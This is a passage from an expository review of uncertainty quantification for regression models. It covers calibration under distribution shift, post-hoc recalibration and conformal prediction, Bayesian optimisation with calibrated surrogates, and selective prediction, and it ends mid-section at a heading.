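Lawal and colleagues trained models to predict an accurate instrument's carbon monoxide readings in an Italian city from the temperature, the humidity and the signals of cheap sensors placed next to the instrument. They trained the models on data from before December 2004 and tested them on the following months. For each input, at most 1.6% of the new values lay outside the training range, but winter conditions and ageing had changed how the sensors responded. The deep ensemble's 95% intervals contained only 77 to 84% of the true values in each month from December to March.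 Validation on held-out hours from before December did not reveal this problem, because coverage there was at least 93%.

This loss of coverage was smaller than on most of the datasets that required extrapolation, so a change in the relation is not necessarily more harmful, although it is harder to notice. An extra input can sometimes reveal the change. If the date had been an input, every winter example would have been outside the training range.

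The ventricle data may contain a hidden change of this kind. Suppose a blurred ultrasound image fits volumes of 40 ml and 80 ml equally well. If the smaller volume is nine times as common in training, the correct prediction is 44 ml with a σ of 12 ml. But if the test data reverse that ratio, the true mean is 76 ml, and the prediction's root mean squared error is 34 ml, almost three times σ. The image is no more unusual than before, so its feature density does not reveal the change.

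In the synthetic images, by contrast, the count or angle is almost fully visible, so an unfamiliar target also means an unfamiliar image. This could explain part of the difference between the synthetic and real results. To detect the change in the ventricle example, someone would have to measure the true volume for some of the new images and compare it with the predictions.

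## Can a wrong variance be corrected after training?

If a regressor's σ is wrong by the same factor everywhere, multiplying it by a constant fixes it. If the factor differs between inputs, fitting a correction requires estimating where σ is too small and where it is too large, which takes more held-out data.

### One factor for every prediction

The simplest correction, σ scaling, multiplies every σ by one number s and leaves the point predictions alone. Levi and colleagues choose the s that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. In terms of the z-scores, the average NLL after scaling is

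ln s + (mean of z²) / (2s²) + terms that do not depend on s.

This is lowest when

s² = mean of z².

Suppose three held-out predictions have residuals of 2, 3 and 8, with σ values of 1, 1 and 2. Dividing each residual by its σ and squaring the result gives z² values of 4, 9 and 16, which average 9.67. The scaling factor s is the square root of that average, about 3.1. Multiplying each σ by s gives corrected values of 3.1, 3.1 and 6.2.

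Three examples are far too few to estimate s in practice. For Gaussian errors, the relative uncertainty of s is roughly 1/√(2n) with n held-out examples, which is 10% with 50 examples and 5% with 200. Very large errors can distort s even more. If the residual of 8 were 80, s would be 23, and every corrected σ would be more than seven times as large.

Scaling corrects the average size of σ but doesn't change how the predictions rank by σ or how σ correlates with the error, so it can't make an uninformative σ informative. Suppose the true standard deviation is 5 for every prediction, but a regressor outputs a σ of 1 or 7 at random, with equal probability. Scaling turns these values into 3.6 and 25. The average z² is now 1, as it should be, but it is 1.96 for predictions with the smaller σ and 0.04 for those with the larger.

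### Evidence from medical images

In *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) tested σ scaling on four tasks. The networks estimated the proportion of tumour cells in breast tissue, a child's age from an image of the hand, the position of a surgical instrument in video, and the position and angle of a needle in a 3D scan. The predictive variance combined the spread of predictions across several dropout passes with the variance the network learned to output.

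σ was too small in all 12 models (three network designs for each of four tasks), and the scaling factor s ranged from 1.26 to 3.98. For one of the age models, the 90% intervals contained only about half of the true ages before scaling. Its s was 2.54. If its errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.54σ, the intervals would contain 48% of the true ages, so a single factor accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. Scaling lowered a binned calibration error in nine models, left it unchanged in two and raised it slightly in one.

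Stopping training earlier would also have given variances of about the right size, but less accurate predictions. σ scaling let Laves and colleagues keep the most accurate version of each network and correct its variance separately.

Laves and colleagues also tried a more flexible correction, a small neural network with 16 hidden units. On the hand images, with 2,000 held-out examples, it did as well as σ scaling or better for all three designs. On the tumour images, with 600, it did worse for all three, and in one case it raised the calibration error from 0.11 to 0.36. They suspect it overfitted the held-out images.

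### Mapping predicted quantiles to observed frequencies

Quantile recalibration can correct the shape of a predictive distribution, which a single scaling factor can't do, for example when the errors are skewed or have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The method in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) first calculates, for each held-out example, the probability that the model gave to values at or below the observed one. In a calibrated model, 10% of these probabilities are below 0.1, 20% are below 0.2, and so on. If the observed frequencies differ, the method learns a function that converts predicted probabilities into observed frequencies, and applies it to new predictions. Kuleshov and colleagues fit this function with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases.

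A forecast of 18 °C with a σ of 2 °C has a predicted 95% quantile of 21.3 °C. If only 80% of the held-out temperatures were below their predicted 95% quantiles, recalibration makes 21.3 °C the 80% quantile. If 95% of them were below their predicted 99.9% quantiles, the forecast's predicted 99.9% quantile, 24.2 °C, becomes its new 95% quantile.

Quantile recalibration lowered the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight small public datasets tested, from an average of 0.12 to 0.03. It helped Bayesian linear regression on six of the eight. This calibration error measures coverage, which the method adjusts directly.

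When all the predictions are Gaussian, quantile recalibration doesn't change the order of their variances either. The predicted probability of falling below a value depends only on how many σ the value is above or below the mean, so R multiplies every σ by the same number. It can also shift each mean by an amount proportional to σ. The order can change only when the predicted distributions differ in shape.

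Levi and colleagues' results for an object detector agree with this account. The detector predicts the position and size of boxes around objects in road scenes. They fitted each correction on about 6,000 images, and the table gives the ENCE on other images.

| Predicted quantity | Before | σ scaling | Quantile recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
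| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

Neither method changed how much σ varied relative to its average. σ scaling did about as well overall, with s only between 1.1 and 1.2.

As with the random regressor of Levi and colleagues, correct coverage after quantile recalibration doesn't show that σ is informative. *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) explains that the method compares frequencies over all cases together, so cases with the same predicted variance may actually have a different one. In *Model-Free Local Recalibration of Neural Networks* (2024), the recalibrated 95% intervals contained about 95% of test values overall, but not within subsets chosen by the input or by the prediction.

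### A comparison on 57 datasets

*A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) compares corrections made after training with penalties that encourage calibration during training. The study used 57 tabular datasets of 135 to 50,000 examples and set aside 15% of each for recalibration. It tested three models. Two output a mixture of three Gaussians, and of these, one model was trained with the NLL and the other with the CRPS. The third model output 64 quantiles.

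The paper is unclear about how many datasets needed a correction. It reports statistically significant miscalibration on 11 of the 57, but also reports a p-value of zero for most datasets, which would make miscalibration significant on most of them. Perhaps 11 is the number of datasets without significant miscalibration.

The corrections after training (versions of quantile recalibration and a conformal method) gave significantly better coverage than the penalties for all three models. However, they usually gave a worse CRPS. This comparison favours the penalties, because Dheur and Ben Taieb chose the strength of each penalty so that the CRPS on validation data rose by at most 10%. They recommend correcting after training when coverage matters most, and penalties when the CRPS or NLL matters too. For the model that output quantiles, the conformal method was better on both coverage and CRPS.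 Combining a penalty with a later correction did not significantly improve coverage, and it made the CRPS and NLL worse.

Filling the gaps in R between held-out examples with straight lines raised the NLL significantly, while using a smooth curve did not raise it much. The corrected probability density is the original density multiplied by the slope of R, and the slopes of the straight segments vary by chance. By a rough calculation, straight lines would worsen the expected NLL of a perfectly calibrated model by about 0.42, regardless of the number of held-out examples.

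### Factors that differ between predictions

A correction can change how Gaussian predictions rank by σ only if it uses different factors for different predictions. One method sorts the held-out predictions by σ, splits them into bins of equal size and calculates a separate factor s for each bin. If s is 3 in one bin and 1 in the next, a σ of 1 in the first bin becomes 3 and a σ of 2 in the second stays at 2, so their order reverses.

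More bins allow finer corrections but leave fewer examples for estimating each factor. With one example per bin, every corrected σ would equal the size of that example's error. The correction would look perfect on the held-out data but be useless for new predictions.

In *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, Pernot (2023) tested bin-wise scaling with several kinds of bins on predicted molecular energies whose σ was about 1.8 times too large. He fitted the scaling factors on 10,000 molecules and tested them on 13,885 others. The table shows the mismatch on the test molecules. The overall score is the absolute value of the logarithm of the mean z², and the other two scores are averages of the same quantity over 100 groups. A score of 0.4 means the mean z² is off by a factor of about 1.5.

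| Correction | Overall | Groups of similar σ | Groups of similar molecular mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| Isotonic regression on σ | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 40 bins by σ | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 80 bins by mass | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 400 bins by σ and mass | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Simulated perfect calibration | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Binning by σ did no better than isotonic regression, which can give two predictions the same σ but can't reverse their order. Neither method did much to reduce the mismatch between light and heavy molecules. Pernot explains that σ was almost unrelated to mass, so every mass range contained a similar mix of σ values, and a correction based on σ affected all the ranges alike.

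Bins based on mass, which should have fixed this, reduced the mismatch by mass to 0.14 on the molecules used for fitting. On new molecules the mismatch was 0.40, worse than with bins based on σ. With 400 bins, each factor came from only 25 molecules, which makes it uncertain by about 14% even for Gaussian errors, and the overall calibration got worse. Pernot concludes that simple corrections of this kind are unlikely to make σ accurate both for each level of σ and for each kind of molecule.

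*Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* reports more success with a neural network that calculates a scaling factor for each atom's uncertainty from a description of the atom's surroundings. For forces in lithium chloride, the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.386 before any correction. Multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor left it at 0.386, because that doesn't change their ranking. Separate factors for four classes of atoms raised it to 0.420, and the network raised it to 0.589.

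After training on catalyst surfaces without platinum, the network also raised the Pearson correlation on surfaces containing platinum from 0.347 to 0.677. The gains on two large general datasets were modest.

This method learns a new model of the error more than it corrects the old σ, since the atom's surroundings supply most of the new information. It can work with few simulations because each contains many atoms. In a test on molecules, the results levelled off after 25 to 50 configurations, or roughly 1,000 to 2,000 atoms. The training loss is a weighted absolute difference between the corrected uncertainty and the size of the error, so the output is not a standard deviation. Without the weights, the best output would be the median absolute error, which is about two thirds of σ for Gaussian errors. The method also lacks the guaranteed coverage of conformal prediction.

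### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a regressor's predictions into intervals with a chosen coverage, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian or that σ is correct. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, describe a version that scales the intervals by σ. For 90% coverage with n held-out examples, it works as follows:

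1. Divide the size of each held-out residual by its σ to get a score.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate 0.9 × (n + 1), round up, and call the score at that position q.
4. For each new input, give the interval from μ − qσ to μ + qσ.

With 99 held-out examples, q is the 90th smallest score. At least nine examples are needed, because with eight, q would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores.

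The guarantee requires the held-out examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is no larger than q with probability at least 90%. If no two scores are equal, this probability is also at most 90% + 1/(n + 1), or 91% with 99 held-out examples.

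These probabilities are averages over possible held-out sets as well as new examples. With a single held-out set of 99 examples, the true coverage typically differs from the average by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 by about 1 point. If the new data come from a different source, the guarantee no longer applies, and coverage can fall as far as it did on images from other hospitals and countries.

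Dheur and Ben Taieb prove that quantile recalibration is a special case of conformal prediction if the observed frequencies are counts divided by n + 1 instead of n. They suggest this explains why both methods did so well on coverage.

A value of q fitted for 90% coverage may not suit other levels. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that σ need not be directly related to the quantiles of the target, and recommends quantile regression where possible. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) combines quantile regression with conformal prediction, using the held-out data to widen or narrow the intervals at both ends. The resulting intervals adapt to noise that varies with the input and tended to be shorter than those of other conformal methods.

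### Why 90% overall may not mean 90% for each group

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all inputs. Suppose a regressor gives every temperature forecast a σ of 1 °C. The residuals are Gaussian, but their true standard deviation is 1 °C on calm days and 1.73 °C on stormy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. With plenty of held-out data, q is about 2.33, so every interval extends 2.33 °C either side of the forecast. The intervals contain the true temperature on 98% of calm days but only 82% of stormy days, which averages to the guaranteed 90%.

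Multiplying σ by another constant before the conformal step would change nothing, because q would shrink or grow to compensate. The relative size of σ on the two kinds of day has to be right. Dewolf and colleagues prove that σ-scaled intervals reach the intended coverage in every group of inputs if the data are independent draws from one source and the target has the form

y = μ(x) + σ(x)ε,

where ε has the same distribution for every input. The model's σ can be too small or too large, provided the factor is the same everywhere. If the errors have heavier tails in one group than in another, however, coverage may differ even when every variance is exactly right.

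Adding a constant to σ can also undo the benefit of a good σ. Some people do this to keep the scores from becoming very large when σ is close to zero, but *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) warns that a constant much larger than σ makes the intervals nearly equal in width. For example, adding 1 to σ values of 0.1 and 0.5 reduces their ratio from 5 to less than 1.4.

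Mondrian conformal prediction guarantees coverage in each group by calculating a separate q for each one. In the weather example, q would be 1.64 on calm days and 2.85 on stormy days, giving 90% coverage on both. Someone has to choose the groups in advance, and each needs its own held-out examples. Splitting 1,000 examples among 20 groups leaves about 50 for each, and Dewolf and colleagues note that data are often scarcest where the noise is strongest. The groups can't shrink to single inputs, because no method can in general guarantee coverage for every input without assumptions about the data distribution.

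## Does honest variance improve Bayesian optimisation?

Bayesian optimisation looks for the best input to an expensive process in as few trials as possible. A chemist might use it to find the recipe with the highest yield when each test takes a day. A regressor learns from the trials so far and predicts the results of untested candidates. Researchers call this regressor the surrogate, because it stands in for the real process. The search repeats four steps:

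1. Fit the surrogate to all past trials.
2. Give each candidate a score that combines its predicted value with its σ.
3. Test the candidate with the best score.
4. Add the result to the data and start again.

Choosing recipes by predicted value alone can trap the search near a good early result, while choosing by σ alone would waste trials on recipes that are unlikely to be good. The score balances the two, so a σ that is too large or too small shifts the balance.

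### How σ affects the choice

The scoring formula is the acquisition function. One of the simplest is the upper confidence bound (UCB),

UCB = μ + κσ,

where the user chooses κ. When the goal is a low value, the search looks for the lowest μ − κσ instead.

Expected improvement (EI) is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero. For a Gaussian prediction and a best result b,

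EI = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ,

where Φ and φ are again the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard Gaussian.

Suppose the best yield so far is 1.0 g. Recipe A has a predicted yield of 1.0 g with a σ of 0.1, and recipe B has a predicted yield of 0.8 g with a σ of 0.4. The table gives their scores with κ = 1, first with these σ values and then with both understated by a factor of three.

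| σ | UCB of A | UCB of B | EI of A | EI of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.040 | 0.079 |
| A third of the correct value | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

Both rules pick B with the correct σ and A with the understated σ. B is probably worse than A but could be much better.

A common factor in σ is easy to offset under UCB. If every σ is a third of its correct size, tripling κ restores the original choice. A third rule, probability of improvement, ranks candidates by their chance of beating b, which is Φ(z), and multiplying every σ by the same number doesn't change that ranking. Errors in the relative sizes of σ are harder to fix because they change how all three rules rank candidates.

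### Why noise should not attract the search

Suppose the chemist has never tried anything like B, so its σ of 0.4 comes entirely from lack of knowledge. Recipe C has the same predicted yield and σ, but the chemist has tested it many times, and its σ comes almost entirely from random variation between batches. The squared errors average 0.16 for both recipes, just as the surrogate predicts. But B's true average yield could easily be 1.2 g, while C's is almost certainly close to 0.8 g. Another test of C might give 1.2 g by chance without revealing a better recipe.

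UCB with the total σ gives B and C the same score, so the search should use epistemic variance, the part that more trials could reduce.

Even noise that is the same for every recipe can distort the choice, so a total variance that tracks observed error perfectly can still misdirect the search. If each test of A and B also had noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 g, their total σ would be 0.41 and 0.57. Their UCB scores would be 1.41 and 1.37, so the rule would switch from B to A, although the noise has no bearing on which recipe is better.

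Leaving out the variance that a network learns to output can also be a mistake when the trials are deterministic simulations. In that case, the variance reflects errors that more trials could reduce, so it contains information about where to explore.

### Do better-calibrated surrogates find better results?

In *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) compared four surrogates on standard mathematical test functions with one to ten inputs. The surrogates were a Gaussian process, a random forest, a deep ensemble and a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for each of its weights. They ran 1,000 searches with each surrogate, and each search had 10 random trials followed by 90 selected by EI.

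Regret is the gap between the best value a search found and the true optimum, measured here in standard deviations of the function. Calibration error is the average squared difference, over 20 predicted quantiles, between the share of test values that should fall below the quantile and the share that does. Foldager and colleagues calculated it on separate test data, once after training on 100 random trials and once after training on the trials from the search.

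| Surrogate | Final regret | Calibration error, random trials | Calibration error, search trials | Correlation of the latter with regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.0013 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0022 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.039 | −0.003 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.56 | 0.089 | 0.119 | −0.32 |
| All four together | – | – | – | 0.16 |

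Across all the searches, higher calibration error went with higher regret. Regret had a correlation of 0.16 with calibration error measured after the search and 0.28 with calibration error measured after random trials. But the association disappeared within each type of surrogate. It came from differences between the types, mainly from the Bayesian neural network, which was poorly calibrated and did worse than choosing trials at random (regret 0.30). Foldager and colleagues conclude that the type of surrogate matters more than its calibration.

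Two features of the data limit what we can conclude from the correlations. First, the Gaussian process and the deep ensemble came so close to the optimum on average that better calibration could have helped them little. Second, the Bayesian network's predicted values must have been systematically off, in addition to its σ. If errors are symmetric around the predictions, the calibration error can't exceed about 1/12, or 0.083, however wrong σ is, and the network's was 0.119.

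Foldager and colleagues ran a more direct test in which they changed only σ, multiplying every value by a constant between 0.01 and 100 before each choice. All four surrogates had their lowest calibration error with a constant above 1, so they were somewhat overconfident. But the Gaussian process and the deep ensemble had their lowest regret with σ unchanged, and moderate changes did little harm to any surrogate.

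Regret rose quickly only once the calibration error passed about 0.08. This is close to the limit of 1/12, so σ had to be almost as wrong as possible before the search got much worse. At the same calibration error, overconfident surrogates did better than underconfident ones. A huge σ is harmful because EI approaches 0.4σ for every candidate as σ grows, so the search picks the most uncertain candidate regardless of its predicted value.

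### Why recalibration has little to work with

Foldager and colleagues also recalibrated the surrogates during the search. They had no spare trials for this, so they left out one past trial at a time, predicted it from the others, and fitted a quantile recalibration to these predictions. On the test functions, calibration error fell for all four surrogates, but regret did not generally improve. It rose from 0.0022 to 0.0038 for the deep ensemble and from 0.032 to 0.040 for the random forest, and hardly changed for the Gaussian process. Total regret, which adds up the gap at every step and so is lower when good values are found early, rose from 6.8 to 8.9 for the Gaussian process and from 10.7 to 12.4 for the deep ensemble.

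Their explanation is that a search produces too few trials to measure calibration. If a model is perfect, the observed coverage of a level p among N independent trials has the variance

p(1 − p)/N.

With 20 trials and a level of 80%, the standard deviation of the observed coverage is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore easily show 70% coverage, and recalibration would then widen its distributions to correct overconfidence that isn't there. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many trials.

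By the same formula, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of about 1/(6N) on average after N trials. With 20 trials this is 0.008, more than the 0.003 that Foldager and colleagues measured for the Gaussian process after random trials. Recalibrating on 20 trials would therefore mostly fit noise.

The trials from a search are not independent draws either, because they cluster where the surrogate expects good results. Leaving one out tests σ mainly in well-explored regions, but the search needs σ in regions it has not explored. The table shows the effect of this clustering. For every surrogate except the Bayesian network, the calibration error was five to eight times as large after a search as after random sampling with the same number of trials.

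In a second experiment, the surrogates tuned the settings of a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Recalibration increased the calibration error on separate test data for both the Gaussian process (from 0.019 to 0.041) and the deep ensemble (from 0.052 to 0.064). The deep ensemble nevertheless had the lowest regret of the four surrogates, with or without recalibration. Each surrogate had only ten runs, so small differences in regret mean little.

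### The case for recalibration

*Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion. Its clearest example is the Forrester function, which has one input, a shallow minimum and a deeper one. A Gaussian process started from three trials that all missed the deeper minimum. Its σ was too small around the deeper minimum, so the search never tried that region and stayed at the shallow one. Recalibration widened the intervals, which had been too narrow, and the search soon reached the deeper minimum. Over five runs, the average minimum found was −0.99 without recalibration and −4.98 with it.

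Even in this example, transforming the observed values before fitting the Gaussian process worked better than recalibration. The transformation alone gave −6.02 in every run. A model that suits the function better may not need its σ corrected.

A second paper, *Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023), tests a method that updates the recalibration after every new observation. It proves that the method's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies in the long run, within a chosen tolerance, for any sequence of data. The guarantee therefore holds even when trials are not independent, as in a search. But the error bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so the guarantee is weak for a search of a few dozen trials.

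The next table gives the average minimum over five runs (lower is better), with standard errors in brackets. Each run used a Gaussian process surrogate and three starting trials.

| Function | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 2 inputs | 9.9 (3.5) | 8.3 (3.4) |
| Six-hump camel, 2 inputs | −0.38 (0.15) | −1.029 (0.002) |
| Ackley, 10 inputs | 14.6 (0.6) | 10.9 (2.3) |
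| Alpine, 10 inputs | 13.9 (1.8) | 12.2 (1.6) |

All four averages improved, but only the gain on the six-hump camel function is clearly larger than chance could explain. If the runs with and without recalibration were independent, the gain of 1.6 on Ackley with two inputs is a third of its standard error, and the gain on Ackley with ten inputs is about 1.6 standard errors.

These searches used the minimising version of UCB. With Gaussian predictions, quantile recalibration changes that rule in the same way for every candidate, which amounts to choosing a new κ. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of honest uncertainty from the benefit of a better κ, and a fixed but well-chosen κ might have done as well. Foldager and colleagues similarly suggest that, with EI, someone who only wants a better balance between exploration and exploitation might do better to tune an exploration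 setting directly.

The results for the probability of improvement are harder to interpret. Deshpande and Kuleshov used this rule on seven more functions and summarised each search by the area under the curve of the best value found so far, which is smaller when the search is faster. Recalibration clearly reduced the area on three functions, barely changed it on two and increased it on two. Yet quantile recalibration should not affect this rule. It passes every predicted probability through the same function, and if that function always increases, the candidate most likely to beat the best result stays the same. The differences must then come from chance or implementation details. One such detail is that they used a Gaussian process as the recalibration function, and a Gaussian process need not always increase.

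### What could reconcile the two sets of results

The number of starting trials is one candidate. Deshpande and Kuleshov varied it on the Forrester function, with these results:

| Starting trials | Area with recalibration | Area without | Runs in which recalibration did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.281 | 0.345 | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 4 of 5 |
| 7 | 0.072 | 0.074 | 2 of 5 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.082 | 2 of 5 |

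The gain disappeared with ten starting trials, the number that Foldager and colleagues used. This is consistent with the trapped-search explanation. Three trials can easily miss the best region and leave the surrogate's σ far too small, in which case almost any widening of σ helps. Ten trials are unlikely to miss that region on a function with one input. Functions with more inputs would need more starting trials for equal coverage, so ten may not be enough in general. The evidence here is also limited to a single function with five runs per row.

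Recalibration helped most with three trials, where sampling error alone would make it help least. The observed coverage of an 80% level then has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so recalibration is at its least reliable. Perhaps it helped by making the search explore more, whether or not the corrected σ was accurate. This could be tested by checking σ against the true function, before and after recalibration, in regions the search had rarely sampled.

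The two groups also looked at different outcomes. One averaged 1,000 searches on 100 functions, which can hide a few functions where recalibration frees a trapped search, while the other used five runs on a handful of functions, few enough that a lucky result can look typical. Deshpande and her colleagues tested recalibration only with Gaussian processes, so the only direct evidence on neural surrogates among these studies comes from Foldager and colleagues, and it is negative.

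### Other tests with neural networks

Later work on neural surrogates also gives mixed results. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compares fifteen surrogates in searches for molecules and materials. Eleven of them learn first from approximate data and then from accurate data that is harder to obtain. On every benchmark, surrogates with higher calibration error tended to have lower regret, with correlations from −0.88 for covalent organic frameworks (porous materials) to −0.08 for molecules used in solar cells. The Gaussian processes were among the best calibrated but were the weakest optimisers on benchmarks that describe molecules by computed properties.

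This correlation compares different types of surrogate, which also differ in the accuracy of their predicted values, so it does not show that poor calibration helps. The paper attributes the success of the transfer-learning surrogates mainly to better predicted values. The pooled results of Foldager and colleagues also compare different types of surrogate, and their correlation was positive because the worst-calibrated surrogate was also the worst optimiser. Here the best-calibrated surrogates had less accurate predicted values, and the sign reversed.

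When the target was polarisability, most acquisition rules that use σ still did better than picking the highest predicted value, but this was not true of every benchmark.

*Graph-Based Bayesian Optimization for Quantum Circuit Architecture Search with Uncertainty Calibrated Surrogates* (2025) reports that batches of candidates with better-calibrated σ led to better circuits under EI. Its surrogate is a neural network that takes a circuit as a graph and gets σ from 30 dropout passes. Calibration may not be the only cause of the improvement, because later batches come from a surrogate with more training data, which could improve both σ and the predicted values.

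*Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) shows that recalibrating a deep ensemble can change the first candidate that EI selects, as in the choice between A and B. The paper explicitly does not claim that the search ends with a better result.

A high correlation between σ and error doesn't show that σ improves Bayesian optimisation either. OmniPred's σ correlated more strongly with its error than the Gaussian process's did, but this was measured on a fixed set of test examples, not on the candidates a search would select.

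### Searching with an ensemble of language models

All the searches above score candidates from a list or a continuous range. This is impractical for proteins or computer programs because the number of possible candidates is enormous. POETS, the method of Menet and colleagues, instead trains a language model to generate promising candidates and estimates uncertainty from an ensemble of such models.

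It relies on a link between a model's probabilities and the rewards it expects. If training maximises reward but penalises departures from the starting model, the best possible model makes high-reward candidates more likely in a precise way. The relationship also works backwards, so the probabilities imply a reward for each candidate a:

implied reward = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + constant.

Here π is the trained model's probability, π₀ is the starting model's, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β = 0.1, the value used for the molecular design tasks, and one ensemble member raises candidate X's probability to 20 times its starting value but leaves candidate Y's unchanged. The implied reward for X is then 0.30 higher than for Y. If another member only doubles X's probability and also leaves Y's unchanged, the implied difference is 0.07. The spread of these implied rewards across members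 is the epistemic uncertainty.

The members of the POETS ensemble share most of their weights and differ only in small additions to the last layer. To make them disagree, POETS counts each new result a random number of times for each member, once on average, so each member ignores about 37% of the results and counts some more than once. On one task, 16 members took only 8% longer to run than a single model, and using more than eight brought little further improvement.

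POETS uses a randomly chosen member to generate each new candidate, without calculating a UCB or an EI. This resembles Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible version of the unknown function and picks the best candidate under it. If A and B were the only recipes and their uncertainties were independent, Thompson sampling would test B 31% of the time. If every σ were understated threefold, that share would fall to 7%.

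The next table gives the best reward found, averaged over 25 runs, on two of the tasks, designing stable proteins and designing quantum circuits. In these runs, POETS also retrains on its last four batches of results. The second method uses an 8-billion-parameter language model to combine and alter good candidates. The third makes random changes without a language model.

| Method | Protein, 500 trials | Protein, 4,000 trials | Circuit, 500 trials | Circuit, 8,000 trials |
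|---|---|---|---|---|
| POETS | 70.4 | 92.1 | 10.45 | 11.52 |
| Evolutionary search with a language model | −3.9 | 26.9 | 10.95 | 11.37 |
| Classical evolution strategy | 7.6 | 72.3 | 10.10 | 12.93 |

POETS was far ahead on proteins after 500 trials, using a 0.7-billion-parameter model trained on protein sequences. By 4,000 trials, an evolutionary search with a 284-billion-parameter model had slightly overtaken it, with a score of 95.8. On circuits, the classical strategy started behind but clearly won in the end, although it needed hand-made rules for altering circuits. A search that doesn't estimate uncertainty can therefore beat one that does when it is practical to run thousands of trials.

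The comparison with a single model is more relevant to whether uncertainty helps. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method with no ensemble, reached only 10.31 on circuits after 8,000 trials. It tended to settle on early candidates, and rewarding it for more varied output did not close the gap with the ensemble. This suggests that disagreement between ensemble members guides the search better than general randomness does. But Menet and colleagues did not compare ensembles whose variances differed in accuracy, so the experiment supports using an ensemble without showing how accurate its variance must be.

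On the molecular design tasks, the correlations between variance and squared error are about 0.5. Because the rewards contain no noise, these correlations compare epistemic variance with the model's own mistakes, which is the right comparison for a search. But they would be the same if every σ were three times too small, even though Thompson sampling would then explore much less. They therefore don't settle whether honest variance improves Bayesian optimisation.

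## Can variance decide which predictions to act on?

In selective prediction, a system acts on some predictions and defers the rest to a person, a measurement or a slower method. The usual rule is to accept a prediction if its σ is at or below a threshold. A large σ is therefore a reason to defer, unlike in Bayesian optimisation, where it is a reason to try a candidate.

*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system by the share of cases it accepts and the mean squared error of those cases. Moving the threshold changes both, and plotting the error against the share accepted gives the risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share accepted, not interval coverage. This curve is the sparsification curve with the share kept on the axis instead of the share discarded. Shah and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Zaoui, Denis and Hebiri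 that, for a fixed share of deferrals, the best rule defers the cases where the target's variance given the input is largest.

### What a deferral is worth

Suppose a company plans its heating from the ten temperature forecasts used earlier. Each squared degree of error costs €1, and the company can replace any forecast with an exact one for €2.50. If σ is correct, acting on a forecast costs σ² euros on average, which is €1 for a σ of 1 °C and €4 for a σ of 2 °C. The company should buy the exact forecast whenever σ is above √2.5, or about 1.6 °C.

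The squared errors averaged 2.34 over all ten forecasts and 1.44 over the five with a σ of 1 °C. Following the rule costs (1.44 + 2.50)/2 = €1.97 per forecast, less than acting on every forecast (€2.34) or replacing every one (€2.50). The next table shows what happens if every σ is four times too small or twice too large.

| σ of the two groups (°C) | Forecasts replaced under the €2.50 rule | Cost under the rule | Cost of replacing the half with the larger σ |
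|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | €1.97 | €1.97 |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 0 | €2.34 | €1.97 |
| 2 and 4 | 10 | €2.50 | €1.97 |

The forecasts are in the same order in every row, so replacing a fixed half always gives the same result. Ranking alone is enough when the number of deferrals is fixed, for example because a radiologist has time to review only 20 scans a day. A rule that compares σ² with the penalty for deferring also requires σ to be the right size.

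The right σ for this comparison depends on how much of the error deferring would remove. The total variance matters when deferring to an exact measurement, which removes the whole error, but a better forecaster with the same information can't remove the noise. If noise made up 3 of the 4 °C² of variance at a σ of 2 °C, deferring to a better forecaster would save at most €1, less than the €2.50 it costs.

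### Promising a level of accuracy

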